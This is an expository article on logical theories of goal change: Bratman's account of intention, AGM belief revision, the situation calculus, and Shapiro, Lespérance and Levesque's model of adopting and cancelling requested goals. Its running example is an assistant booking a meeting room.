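# Logical theories of goal change and goal revision

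## Goals, beliefs and the problem of changing them

Logical theories of goal change set out, in a formal language, how an agent (a person or a computer program) should change its goals when it learns something, receives a request or has a request withdrawn. They combine two older lines of work: the logic of belief revision, which sets conditions on how a rational agent changes its beliefs about facts, and the philosophy of intention, which explains why people make plans and keep to them. The theories have a partly practical motive. *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) observes that people predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, and aims to give machines a similar ability. Both beliefs and goals will change in a changing world, so the machine needs an account of how each changes.

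Suppose that on Monday a manager asks an assistant to book Room 4 for a team meeting on Thursday at two. The assistant agrees. On Tuesday the caretaker tells her that Room 4 is closed for repairs all week, and she starts looking for another room. On Wednesday the manager withdraws the request because the team no longer needs to meet, and the assistant stops looking.

Either message would be enough to make her stop trying to book Room 4, but for different reasons. The caretaker's news is about the building and doesn't change the purpose of the meeting, so she tries other rooms and could go back to Room 4 if the repairs finished early. The manager's message removes her reason for booking any room without giving her news about the rooms themselves, so she would have no interest in Room 4 even if it reopened.

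### Desires, goals and intentions

A *desire* is something an agent wants, whether or not it is possible, compatible with the agent's other desires, or being acted on. The assistant may rationally want both to sit in on Thursday's meeting and to leave work at noon that day. A *goal* is a condition that the agent wants to hold in the future, for example that the team has Room 4 on Thursday at two. Models differ in what else they require of a goal. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and the agent to believe that it can achieve them, so its goals are a selection from its desires. An *intention* is a goal or action that the agent has committed to. For example, the assistant intends to ring the facilities desk before lunch.

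The notion of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action (Bratman 1987). In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gave two reasons for settling some things in advance instead of deciding everything when the time comes. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce at the moment of action, so deciding early lets careful thought shape later conduct. Second, people need to coordinate, both with others and with their own other activities. Once the assistant has settled on Thursday at two, the rest of the team can arrange their day around it, and she can work out the means, such as whom to call.

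An intention can play this role only if it resists reconsideration. Bratman's example is someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, though she can still afford them. The higher price weakens the case for the theatre. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, had compared an intention to an interim report and held that it gives no general reason to go on once the judgement behind it turns out wrong. Bratman disagrees because reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans that rest on the first one. Sometimes a fresh look would change the agent's mind, but the gain would not be worth the trouble. It is then reasonable for her to carry out an intention that she would reasonably have dropped had she stopped to think. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, so Bratman applies the test to their habits. Not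 reconsidering is reasonable when it comes from habits whose long-run effect on satisfying the agent's rational desires is good enough.

Other news forces an agent to reconsider. Nobody can rationally intend to do something she believes she cannot do, so on Tuesday the assistant has to reconsider Room 4. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched a design for a reasoning agent with limited time and computing power, and described what happens when the agent comes to believe it cannot carry out a plan. If the plan was a means to a further end, the larger plan now has a gap, and the agent normally looks for other means. If it was not, the desire that led to the plan may survive and lead to new deliberation when an opportunity comes up. Room 4 was a means to the meeting, so the assistant turns to Room 6.

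In lectures outlined in Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), Bratman returned to the question of how well founded these norms are. People often desire things they cannot have together, so why should plans be different? He granted that it can sometimes seem better to pursue one's ends through inconsistent intentions. Most logical models of goal change simply assume the consistency requirement.

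### Goals as what holds in every wanted future

To make these notions exact, logicians use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be or might turn out. An accessibility relation picks out the worlds compatible with what the agent believes, and the agent believes a statement when it is true in all of them. The same device serves for goals. A second accessibility relation, G, picks out the worlds compatible with what the agent wants:

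Goal(φ) holds if and only if φ is true in every world that G picks out.

Because goals concern the future, the worlds must extend through time. Some models use infinite timelines, others use finite paths of events, and Rao and Georgeff use trees whose branches represent the choices still open to the agent.

Suppose the assistant considers four futures, in which the team has (1) Room 4 with coffee, (2) Room 4 without coffee, (3) Room 6 without coffee, and (4) no room at all. She wants futures 1 and 2. "The team has Room 4" is true in both, so it is a goal. "There is coffee" is true in only one, so neither coffee nor its absence is a goal. If the manager now asks for coffee as well, the assistant can adopt that goal by discarding future 2. She gains goals by discarding futures and loses goals by restoring them, but the definition doesn't determine which futures to restore. To drop the goal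 of having Room 4, she could restore future 3, future 4, or both, and she would end up with different goals in each case. She also must not discard every future. Any statement is true in all members of an empty set, so she would then have every condition and its opposite as goals.

The definition has the awkward consequence that whatever follows logically from a goal is also a goal, so each part of a two-part goal is a goal in its own right. Shapiro and colleagues repeat Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack's warning that someone may want to hold a defused bomb without having the goal of holding the bomb if it is live.

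The link between goals and beliefs causes worse problems. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which gave the first influential formal theory of Bratman's ideas, requires the goal worlds to be a subset of the belief worlds, a constraint called realism. This usefully prevents an agent with consistent goals from having a goal that it believes to be impossible. But anything the agent believes inevitable is then true in all its goal worlds and so counts as a goal. For example, a patient who believes that fillings always hurt and has the goal of getting a filling also has the goal of being in pain.

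Rao and Georgeff avoid this result by requiring a weaker link between belief worlds and goal worlds. Each belief world must have a goal world that consists of some of its branches, but there may also be goal worlds that belong to no belief world. One of these can contain a painless filling. Pain is then absent from at least one goal world, so it is not a goal, even though the patient still believes it is unavoidable. The drawback is that the patient's goal worlds now include one that the patient believes is impossible.

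Rao and Georgeff treat intentions similarly, as what holds in all the worlds that the agent has committed itself to bringing about. Cohen and Levesque instead define intentions in terms of the agent's beliefs and goals over time and the conditions under which it gives up a goal. In Rao and Georgeff's summary, a fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a relativized commitment also drops the goal when it comes to believe some further condition. If the assistant were fanatically committed, she would keep looking for a room on Wednesday after hearing that the manager no longer wants the meeting, because she has not found one and still believes that she can. She would stop at this news only if her commitment had depended from the outset on the manager's wanting the meeting.

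### How beliefs change

The standard theory of belief change is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents what an agent believes by a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. This makes the agent a perfect logician, which no one is. One defence, due to Isaac Levi, is that the set records what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has drawn the conclusions. Let B be such a belief set, and let Cn(X) stand for all the logical consequences of a set X. (The literature mostly writes K for the belief set, a letter that the situation calculus uses for something else.)

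*Expansion* adds a sentence p and removes nothing: B + p = Cn(B ∪ {p}). *Contraction*, written B ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. *Revision*, written B * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

On Monday the assistant believes that Room 4 is open (o) and that if it is open, the team will meet (o → m), so she also believes that the team will meet (m). On Tuesday she learns that the room is not open (¬o). If she simply added ¬o to her beliefs, which is called expansion, she would believe both o and ¬o, and everything follows from a contradiction. She has to revise her beliefs instead, and the Levi identity breaks revision into two steps: B * p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p. She first gives up o and then adds ¬o.

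The AGM postulates constrain the result.

| Postulate | Revision by p | Contraction by p |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | B * p = Cn(B * p). The new set contains all its consequences. | B ÷ p = Cn(B ÷ p). Likewise. |
| Success | p ∈ B * p. The agent comes to believe p. | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ Cn(B ÷ p). The agent stops believing p. |
| Inclusion | B * p ⊆ B + p. Revision adds no more than expansion would. | B ÷ p ⊆ B. Contraction adds no beliefs. |
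| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ B, then B * p = B + p. Without a conflict, revision is expansion. | If p ∉ B, then B ÷ p = B. Giving up what one does not believe changes nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is B * p. | No counterpart. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, B * p = B * q. | If p and q are logically equivalent, B ÷ p = B ÷ q. |
| Recovery | No counterpart. | B ⊆ (B ÷ p) + p. Giving up p and then adding it back restores every old belief. |

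After revising by ¬o, the assistant can satisfy all the postulates whether she still believes that the team will meet, believes that it will not, or has no view. The outcome depends on what she gave up in the contraction step. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson described this step using a selection function, which picks the best of the largest subsets of B that do not imply the unwanted sentence. Only the beliefs shared by all the selected subsets are kept. They proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when some selection function generates it in this way. One way to make the selection orderly is to rank beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning their value in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. For instance, single facts should generally be given up before laws of nature.

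Two of the postulates are contentious even for beliefs. Success is disputed for revision because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept on any report. Recovery is disputed for contraction, although it fits some cases. Someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket does seem to end up where she began. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample, in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On hearing that the book is a novel, the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to have kept the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and likewise for the daughter, so the report would restore her belief in both, though nobody would reason that way. Logicians still have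 not found a plausible contraction operation on logically closed sets that avoids Recovery.

### Situations, actions and knowledge

The AGM model takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set. It does not explicitly represent time or record who supplied the sentence or what the agent did beforehand. This is not enough to model goals that arise from a request on Monday and lapse with a cancellation on Wednesday, so several of the main theories of goal change use the *situation calculus*, a logical language that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced in the 1960s and Raymond Reiter later developed into a full theory of action.

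A situation is a possible state of the domain together with the sequence of actions that led to it. The constant S₀ names the actual initial situation, and do(a, s) names the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. If the assistant rings the facilities desk and then writes to the team, the result is do(WRITE, do(RING, S₀)), a term that records the whole history. Other initial situations represent other ways the domain might have started, and each is the root of its own tree of possible histories.

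A *fluent* is a fact or value that can change from one situation to the next. For each fluent a *successor state axiom* gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action. The following example comes from Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2000). There are two rooms, and the action LEAVE takes the agent from whichever room it is in to the other. The fluent InR₁(s) means that the agent is in room 1 in situation s. Its axiom is:

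InR₁(do(a, s)) ≡ (¬InR₁(s) ∧ a = LEAVE) ∨ (InR₁(s) ∧ a ≠ LEAVE)

The agent is in room 1 after an action if and only if it was in room 2 and left, or was already in room 1 and did something other than leave. Suppose the agent starts in room 2, so InR₁(S₀) is false. After LEAVE, the first half of the formula is satisfied and the agent is in room 1. If it then checks whether the light is on, the second half is satisfied and it is still in room 1. A second LEAVE satisfies neither half, so the agent is back in room 2. The axiom covers every action, including the many that don't affect the agent's location. This is how Reiter dealt with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without a separate axiom for each case.

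Knowledge fits into the same scheme. The relation K(agt, s′, s) holds when the agent, in situation s, thinks that s′ might be the actual situation. To know φ is for φ to be true in every such alternative:

Know(agt, φ, s) ≝ ∀s′ (K(agt, s′, s) ⊃ φ[s′])

where φ[s′] means that φ is true in s′. K has its own successor state axiom. After an ordinary action, the agent's new alternatives are the results of doing that action in each of the old alternatives where it was possible. After the action INFORM(informer, agt, φ), they are the same except that the ones where φ was false drop out. Say that on Tuesday morning the assistant has two alternatives, one with Room 4 open and one with it closed. The caretaker informs her that it is closed, the first alternative disappears, and she knows that it is closed.

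In *Goal Change* the actual situation is always among the agent's alternatives, and an informer can pass on only what the informer knows. Knowledge in this sense is always true and only grows, because information only removes alternatives. The assistant who was sure on Monday that Room 4 was open had a false belief, which K alone cannot represent.

Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues (2000) handle such mistakes by giving each initial situation a plausibility number, where lower means more plausible. The agent believes whatever holds in the most plausible of its alternatives. In their example, the agent is in room 2 and has two alternatives, one with the light in room 1 on and one with it off. The second is more plausible, so the agent believes that the light is off. Still believing this, it walks into room 1 and senses that the light is on. This eliminates the alternative with the light off,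 so the agent now believes that the light is on. If the two alternatives had been equally plausible at the start, the agent would have had no opinion about the light, and sensing it would have been a simple expansion.

Walking between the rooms also changed the agent's beliefs about where it was, but only because the world had changed. Logicians call this *update* and distinguish it from revision, which has separate postulates. In this model, the agent believes after an update that its earlier belief was correct at the time, and after a revision that it was mistaken. The assistant's case is an update if Room 4 closed on Tuesday morning, and a revision if it had been shut since the weekend.

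### Why goals are harder

One obstacle to adapting all this to goal change, with wants in place of beliefs, is that goals depend on beliefs. The caretaker's news led the assistant to drop a goal, although he told her nothing about what to want. A theory of goal change therefore has to cover both new wants and new facts, while a theory of belief change can leave out wants, because wanting Room 4 to be open is no reason to think that it is.

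Goals also conflict differently from beliefs. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, and observation may show which. Goals are not true or false, so if the assistant wishes both to attend the meeting and to leave at noon, and cannot do both, she has to choose. The theory must then specify what happens to the other goal, which may be worth keeping in some form in case the chosen one later lapses. For this reason, *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) makes a lower-ranked goal inactive when it clashes with others, whereas earlier accounts would have dropped it permanently.

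Other people can also set an agent's goals. The caretaker could inform the assistant only of what he knew to be true, but a manager can request anything, including things that conflict with what a colleague requested an hour before. If the assistant adopted every request, as the Success postulate requires, she would soon have goals that she could not jointly achieve. Withdrawing a request also has no close parallel in the AGM model, because contraction by p removes p wherever it came from. If a second colleague had separately asked for Room 4, the manager's change of mind on Wednesday should have cancelled only the manager's request, so the theory needs a record of who asked for what. The 2005 model keeps a history of requests and uses it in place of an entrenchment ranking.

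In that paper, Shapiro and colleagues remarked that goal change had "not received much attention", despite the discussion of belief change. They ended by leaving others to work out whether belief revision and goal revision differ in an essential way that calls for different solutions, and which postulates goal change should satisfy if the ones for belief do not fit.

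## Adopting a goal on request and dropping it on cancellation

The assistant adopted a goal when the manager asked for Room 4 and dropped it when the manager withdrew the request. Shapiro and colleagues built their 2005 model around these two events. Earlier versions of the model, from 1998 and 2001, covered adopting goals but not dropping them. The agent in the 2005 model adopts any goal that anyone requests, unless it already has a conflicting goal, and keeps the new goal until the requester cancels the request.

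### Wanted paths

The model represents what an agent wants by an accessibility relation, W. W(agt, s′, s) means that in situation s the agent regards s′ as a situation in which everything it wants is true. If an agent wants to become a millionaire, it is a millionaire in every situation accessible through W, though some of these situations may be far in the future. W does not depend on what the agent knows.

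A situation includes its whole history, so s′ also fixes a path, the course of events that leads up to it. To judge a goal on that path, one has to know which point on it is the present. Shapiro and colleagues therefore evaluate goals on a pair of situations, Now and Then. Then is the end of the path, and Now is some point on the way there. In *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) write the goal of becoming richer as:

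TotalAssets(Then) > TotalAssets(Now)

The agent may not know exactly which situation it is in. The knowledge relation K supplies the candidates for Now, and the agent has the goal ψ if ψ is true on every wanted path that runs through one of them:

Goal(agt, ψ, s) ≝ ∀s′, s″ (W(agt, s′, s) ∧ K(agt, s″, s) ∧ s″ ≼ s′ ⊃ ψ[s″, s′])

Here s″ ≼ s′ means that s″ is s′ or a situation in the history of s′, and ψ[s″, s′] means that ψ is true with s″ as Now and s′ as Then. A wanted path affects the agent's goals only if it runs through a situation the agent considers possible. The model thus keeps Cohen and Levesque's constraint that goals must fit what the agent takes to be possible, while storing wants and knowledge separately.

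New information can therefore change an agent's goals without changing W. Suppose the assistant wants a room for the team and does not mind which. Only Rooms 4 and 6 are large enough, and she does not know whether Room 4 is open. The team meets in Room 4 on some of her wanted paths and in Room 6 on others, so neither room is a goal. Then the caretaker tells her that Room 4 is closed all week. The situations in which it is open leave K, and the paths that run through them no longer help determine her goals. On all the remaining wanted paths the team meets in Room 6, so having Room 6 is now a goal, although nobody asked for it.

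### How requests and cancellations change W

W has its own successor state axiom:

W(agt, s′, do(a, s)) ≡ (W(agt, s′, s) ∧ ¬W⁻(agt, a, s′, s)) ∨ W⁺(agt, a, s′, s)

The agent wants a path after action a if and only if either a adds the path (W⁺), or the agent already wanted it and a does not remove it (W⁻). Only REQUEST actions remove paths and only CANCELREQUEST actions add them, so all other actions leave W unchanged.

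A request for ψ removes the paths on which ψ is false, provided that the agent does not already have the goal ¬ψ:

W⁻(agt, a, s′, s) ≝ ∃reqr, ψ, s″ (K(agt, s″, s) ∧ s″ ≼ s′ ∧ a = REQUEST(reqr, agt, ψ) ∧ ¬ψ[do(a, s″), s′] ∧ ¬Goal(agt, ¬ψ, s))

The condition about ¬ψ keeps the agent's goals consistent. If ψ is false on every wanted path, adopting it would leave no wanted paths, so the agent ignores the request. The test also detects indirect conflicts, because an agent whose goals imply ¬ψ has ¬ψ as a goal too. Shapiro and colleagues call this a simple way of handling conflicts and leave other ways, such as giving priority to the agent's owner, for later work.

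The formula evaluates ψ from do(a, s″), the moment just after the request. This matters for goals such as "the very next action is to get some coffee". If ψ were evaluated just before the request, the next action would be the request itself, so the goal would be false on every path where the request takes place.

Cancellation is harder, because the agent has to recover paths that it has discarded. The history of requests determines which ones come back:

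W⁺(agt, a, s′, s) ≝ ∃sᵢ, a₁ (W(agt, s′, sᵢ) ∧ do(a₁, sᵢ) ≼ s ∧ CANCELS(a, a₁) ∧ ∀a\*, s\* (do(a₁, sᵢ) ≺ do(a\*, s\*) ≼ s ⊃ ¬W⁻(agt, a\*, s′, s\*)))

In this formula, a₁ is the original request, sᵢ is the situation in which it arrived, and a\* stands for each action since then. A path returns if the agent wanted it just before the request and no later request excludes it. The last part of the formula ensures that cancelling one request does not undo another.

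Anyone can make a request at any time, but only the person who made it can cancel it, and the cancellation must repeat the goal in its original form. The model compares formulas by form, not meaning, so a cancellation of "coffee and Room 4" does not match a request for "Room 4 and coffee". Shapiro and colleagues mention the same restriction for INFORM actions and say it would not be difficult to remove.

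### Two requests and a cancellation

Suppose that Thursday can turn out in five ways for the team:

1. Room 4 with coffee
2. Room 4 without coffee
3. Room 6 with coffee
4. Room 6 without coffee
5. No room and no coffee

The assistant starts with no preference, so she wants all five paths in the sense of W. Each path includes the messages that she is about to receive. (Once a message arrives, the paths on which nobody sends it stop counting, because they no longer run through a situation that she considers possible.)

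| Event | Change to W | Wanted paths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| The manager requests Room 4 | Removes 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2 |
| A colleague requests coffee | Removes 2 | 1 |
| The manager cancels the request for Room 4 | Restores 3 | 1, 3 |

When the manager's request is cancelled, any of the five paths could come back, because the assistant wanted all of them just before that request. But the colleague's request excludes paths 2, 4 and 5, which leaves only path 3 to restore. She now wants coffee for the team and does not mind which room they have. If she had restored everything that the manager's request removed, paths 4 and 5 would also have come back, and she would have lost the goal of having coffee.

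The assistant had already dropped paths 4 and 5 when the colleague asked for coffee. The request still counts as excluding them, because W⁻ depends on whether ψ is false on a path, not on whether the assistant still wanted that path. The assistant also keeps the goal of having some room, since none of the five paths has coffee without a room.

### Only goals

Because each part of a joint goal is itself a goal, an agent that wants to be holding a defused bomb might set about holding it first. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, modelled intention without the standard modal logics that other theories used. Shapiro and colleagues adapt an idea from that model, the *only goal*, which is a formula that is true on all the wanted paths and on no others:

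OGoal(agt, ψ, s) ≝ ∀s′, s″ (K(agt, s″, s) ∧ s″ ≼ s′ ⊃ (W(agt, s′, s) ≡ ψ[s″, s′]))

An agent has four possible paths, which differ in whether it ends up holding the bomb and whether the bomb is defused or live. The agent wants only the path on which it holds a defused bomb. "The agent holds the bomb" is true on that path, so it is a goal. It is not an only goal, because it is also true on the path where the agent holds a live bomb. "The agent holds the bomb and the bomb is defused" is true only on the wanted path, so it is an only goal, a single statement of everything the agent wants.

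How a requester divides up a request also determines what they can cancel later. Suppose someone sends the agent one request to hold the bomb and another to have it defused. The agent then wants only the path on which it holds a defused bomb. If the requester cancels the request for defusing, the agent again wants the path with the live bomb too, so its goal is to hold the bomb whether it is live or not. If the requester had asked for both in a single request, they could have cancelled it only as a whole.

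### Scheduling meetings

Shapiro and colleagues apply the model to a system that schedules meetings. Each person has a personal agent that manages their diary, and organizer agents set up meetings on behalf of a chair. They specify the system in ConGolog, a concurrent programming language whose semantics is based on the situation calculus.

The organizer asks each participant's personal agent to adopt the goal that its owner be at the meeting throughout a given period. It waits until it knows whether anyone has declined. If someone has, it cancels the request with all the participants, and the agents that had accepted drop the goal. Finally, it informs the chair of the outcome. Declining a meeting means not having it as a goal, so a personal agent needs no separate procedure for deciding. The axiom for W determines whether the agent adopts the goal, and its program only has to report the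 result. The organizer can rely on these reports because agents can inform others only of what they know.

The same three authors return to the system in a chapter of *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems*, a book edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer (2010). In their example, one organizer wants to bring together persons 1 and 3 from 12:00 to 2:00, and another wants persons 2 and 3 from 1:30 to 2:45. The meetings overlap by half an hour, so the result depends on which organizer's request person 3's agent accepts. If the organizer of the 12:00 meeting asks first, person 3's agent already has a conflicting goal when the request for 1:30 arrives, and declines. The organizer of the 1:30 meeting then cancels its requests, and person 2's agent, which had accepted, drops the goal. The cancellation does not affect person 3's agent, which never adopted the goal.

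The example assumes that every agent is aware of every message, including messages between other agents. Shapiro and Lespérance had introduced encrypted messages in 2001 so that only the intended recipient could learn the contents.

### What the theorems guarantee

Shapiro and colleagues prove that if an agent does not have the goal ¬ψ, it will have the goal ψ immediately after a request for ψ. They also prove that if an agent's only goal is ψ, its only goal after a request for ψ′ will be ψ ∧ ψ′, provided that ψ′ does not conflict with its goals and that it knows the request itself does not affect whether ψ is true.

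An agent also keeps a goal ψ through an action if the action is not a cancellation addressed to the agent and the agent knows that it will not make ψ false where ψ would otherwise have been true. The theorem excludes every cancellation, not only that of ψ, because an agent may have a goal as a by-product of another request. For example, the manager's request for Room 4 also gave the assistant the goal of having a room, and she would have lost that goal if the manager had cancelled the request before anyone mentioned coffee.

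The goal of becoming richer shows why the condition about knowledge is necessary. Suppose an agent has $100 and wants to end up with more than it has now, so its wanted paths all end with more than $100. Someone then gives it $50. A path that ends with $120 is still a wanted path, because a gift is neither a request nor a cancellation. But $120 is less than the $150 the agent now has, so it no longer has the goal of ending up richer than it is now. It still has the goal of ending up richer than it was before the gift. The book edited by Dastani and colleagues expresses this with an operator, Prev, where Prev(ψ) means that ψ is true when measured from the previous moment. After any action other than a cancellation, an agent that had the goal ψ has the goal Prev(ψ), whatever it knows about the action's effects. The condition about knowledge is necessary only to get from Prev(ψ) back to ψ.

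The theorem on contraction is much narrower. It applies to an agent whose only goal is ψ. If someone requests ψ′ and later cancels the request, ψ is again the agent's only goal. The proof assumes that this person requested ψ′ only once, that no other request or cancellation came in between, and that the truth of ψ on a path does not depend on which moment counts as the present. Shapiro and colleagues say they could weaken the last assumption. Even so, the theorem does not cover the Room 4 and coffee example, where another request arrived before the cancellation.

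The remaining theorems concern *introspection*, an agent's knowledge of its own goals. W can differ from one situation to another, so the definitions alone allow the assistant to consider possible a situation in which she wants something else. She could then have a goal without knowing that she has it. Two constraints on K and W rule this out:

- For *positive introspection*, K must be transitive, so that whatever seems possible from a possible situation is itself possible. W must also contain every path that the agent would want in any situation it considers possible. If the agent has a goal, it then knows that it has it.
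- For *negative introspection*, K must be Euclidean, which means that any two situations the agent considers possible are possible relative to each other. The agent must also want, in each of them, every path that it actually wants. If it lacks a goal, it then knows that it lacks it.

Both constraints on W apply only to paths that run through a situation the agent considers possible. Together they ensure that the agent's wants are effectively the same in all the situations that might be the actual one. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if all these constraints hold in the initial situations, they hold after any sequence of possible actions, so users of the model have to check them only at the start.

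### Where cancellation fails

Shapiro and colleagues say that a cancellation should make W what it would have been if the request had never happened. Their definition does not always achieve this.

Suppose that after the manager has requested Room 4, the colleague asks for Room 6 instead of coffee. The assistant wants only paths 1 and 2, so she already has the goal of not having Room 6, and she ignores the colleague. When the manager then cancels, all five paths are restored, because W⁺ evaluates each later request against the goals the agent had when it arrived, and the colleague's request excluded nothing at that point. The assistant now has no preference between the rooms. If the manager had never asked for Room 4, she would have accepted the colleague's request and would want only paths 3 and 4.

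A scheduling system could lose meetings this way. If person 1's agent had also declined the 12:00 meeting because of an earlier engagement, the organizer would have cancelled it and person 3 would have been free at 1:30. But person 3's agent would not have reconsidered the 1:30 meeting unless the organizer had asked again.

Cancelling two requests causes a different problem. At the end of the table, the assistant wants paths 1 and 3. If the colleague then cancels the request for coffee, no request is outstanding, so the assistant should want all five paths again. But just before the colleague's request she wanted only paths 1 and 2, so only path 2 returns. She is left wanting paths 1, 2 and 3, and still has the goal that the team have either Room 4 or coffee. The same three paths remain if the colleague cancels before the manager does.

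Repeating a request makes it impossible to cancel. Suppose the manager asks for Room 4 on Monday, asks again on Tuesday and cancels on Wednesday. The assistant wanted paths 3, 4 and 5 before Monday's request, but Tuesday's request excludes them. Just before Tuesday's request she wanted only paths 1 and 2, which she still wants. So the cancellation restores no paths, and further cancellations would not help. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom does not handle nested requests for the same goal, and they assume that each cancellation has only one matching request in the history.

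The model also has no way to remove a goal except by cancelling a request. An agent therefore keeps any goal it had from the outset, and it does not drop a goal when it learns that the goal is impossible. The second problem was the first to be addressed in later versions. Shapiro and colleagues were also dissatisfied with W⁺ because it refers to a whole sequence of situations, so proofs about it often need induction. They hoped to find a simpler definition.

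### A record of outstanding requests

A simpler definition appears in the journal version, *Goal Change in the Situation Calculus* by Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2007). Shapiro and Brewka set it out in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*. The model no longer has a successor state axiom for W. Instead, it has one for a relation REQUESTED, which lists the requests that the agent has adopted and the paths that each of them excludes:

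REQUESTED(agt, ψ, s′, do(a, s)) ≡ (∃reqr (a = REQUEST(reqr, agt, ψ)) ∧ W⁻(agt, ψ, a, s′, s)) ∨ (REQUESTED(agt, ψ, s′, s) ∧ ¬∃reqr (a = CANCELREQUEST(reqr, agt, ψ)))

An entry for ψ and s′ appears when someone requests ψ and ψ is false on s′, and it stays until someone cancels ψ. As before, the agent adopts a goal only if it has no conflicting one. (Shapiro and Brewka state this condition in their text but leave it out of their formula for W⁻.) W then follows from the record:

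W(agt, s′, s) ≝ ∀ψ ¬REQUESTED(agt, ψ, s′, s)

The agent wants exactly the paths that no outstanding request excludes. In the example, the entry for Room 4 excludes paths 3, 4 and 5, and the entry for coffee excludes 2, 4 and 5. When the manager cancels, only the entry for coffee is left and the assistant wants paths 1 and 3, as she did under the 2005 axiom. When the colleague cancels too, the record is empty and she wants all five paths again. A single cancellation now also undoes repeated requests, because the manager's requests on Monday and Tuesday share one entry.

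The record has its own drawbacks. It starts out empty, so at first the agent wants every path, and all its later wants come from other people's requests. The 2005 axiom allowed an agent to start with its own wants. Also, in Shapiro and Brewka's version, an entry does not name the requester. If the manager and the colleague both ask for Room 4 and the manager cancels, the assistant loses the goal, even though the colleague still wants the room. Under the 2005 axiom she would have kept it, whichever of them asked first. Adding the requester to each entry would solve this.

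The 2010 chapter in the book edited by Dastani and colleagues nevertheless uses the 2005 axiom and still lists repeated requests and conflicting requests as future work. The record Shapiro and Brewka describe does not help with conflicting requests, because it contains only requests the agent has adopted. When the manager cancels Room 4, the record has no entry for the colleague's request for Room 6, so the assistant cannot revive it.

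## Goals that come to seem impossible, achieved or possible again

So far the assistant gives up a goal only when someone cancels a request, but the caretaker's news on Tuesday should also stop her trying to book Room 4. Logicians studied such cases long before the request model, when they asked how long an agent should keep a goal.

### Persistent goals

The central notion in Cohen and Levesque's theory is the *persistent goal*. An agent x has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to be true later, believes that p is false now, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be:

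P-GOAL(x, p) ≝ GOAL(x, LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER(p)))

BEFORE(α, β) means that β does not become true until α has, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it, so doing it by accident does not fulfill the intention.

In the relativized version, the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that some condition q, such as the manager wanting the meeting, is false. But q can be anything, and *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that Cohen and Levesque leave these other reasons for giving up a goal unanalysed.

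The definition also treats each goal separately. Suppose the assistant has two persistent goals for Thursday, to sit in on the meeting and to catch the four o'clock train, and then learns that the meeting will run until five. She can still do either one, so under the definition she may not give up either. But Cohen and Levesque also require that all her goals be true together in some future she believes possible. No such future remains, so their theory cannot describe an agent in her position.

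### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff compare three strategies for keeping an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer has the corresponding goal. Their axiom for the single-minded agent is:

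INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))

Here ◇φ means that φ is true at some point, "inevitable" means "on every branch of the future", and "optional" means "on at least one branch". U means "until". The other two axioms differ only in what follows U.

| Strategy | Tuesday: Room 4 is closed | Wednesday: the team no longer needs to meet |
|---|---|---|
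| Blind | Still intends to have Room 4, and so cannot believe the news | Still intends to find a room |
| Single-minded | Drops Room 4 | Still intends to find a room |
| Open-minded | Drops Room 4 | Stops looking, if she has given up the goal of a meeting |

The odd entry for the blind agent follows from two other axioms. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent believes its intentions are possible, so if the assistant cannot give up Room 4, she cannot come to believe that it is out of reach. They also assume that no intention lasts forever. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will inevitably come to believe this. Blind commitment therefore fits only an agent that never comes to believe its goal is impossible.

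A single-minded agent reaches the same successful outcome if it keeps believing until then that success is possible. Rao and Georgeff point out that no agent can guarantee it will keep this belief, because that depends on the world. They therefore add a theorem about an agent that acts on an intention at every moment and does not lose its belief in eventual success as a result of acting. They also describe a mixed strategy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. An assistant who followed it could give up the meeting altogether, but while she still wanted the meeting, she would not swap Room 6 for another room as long as she believed she could get Room 6.

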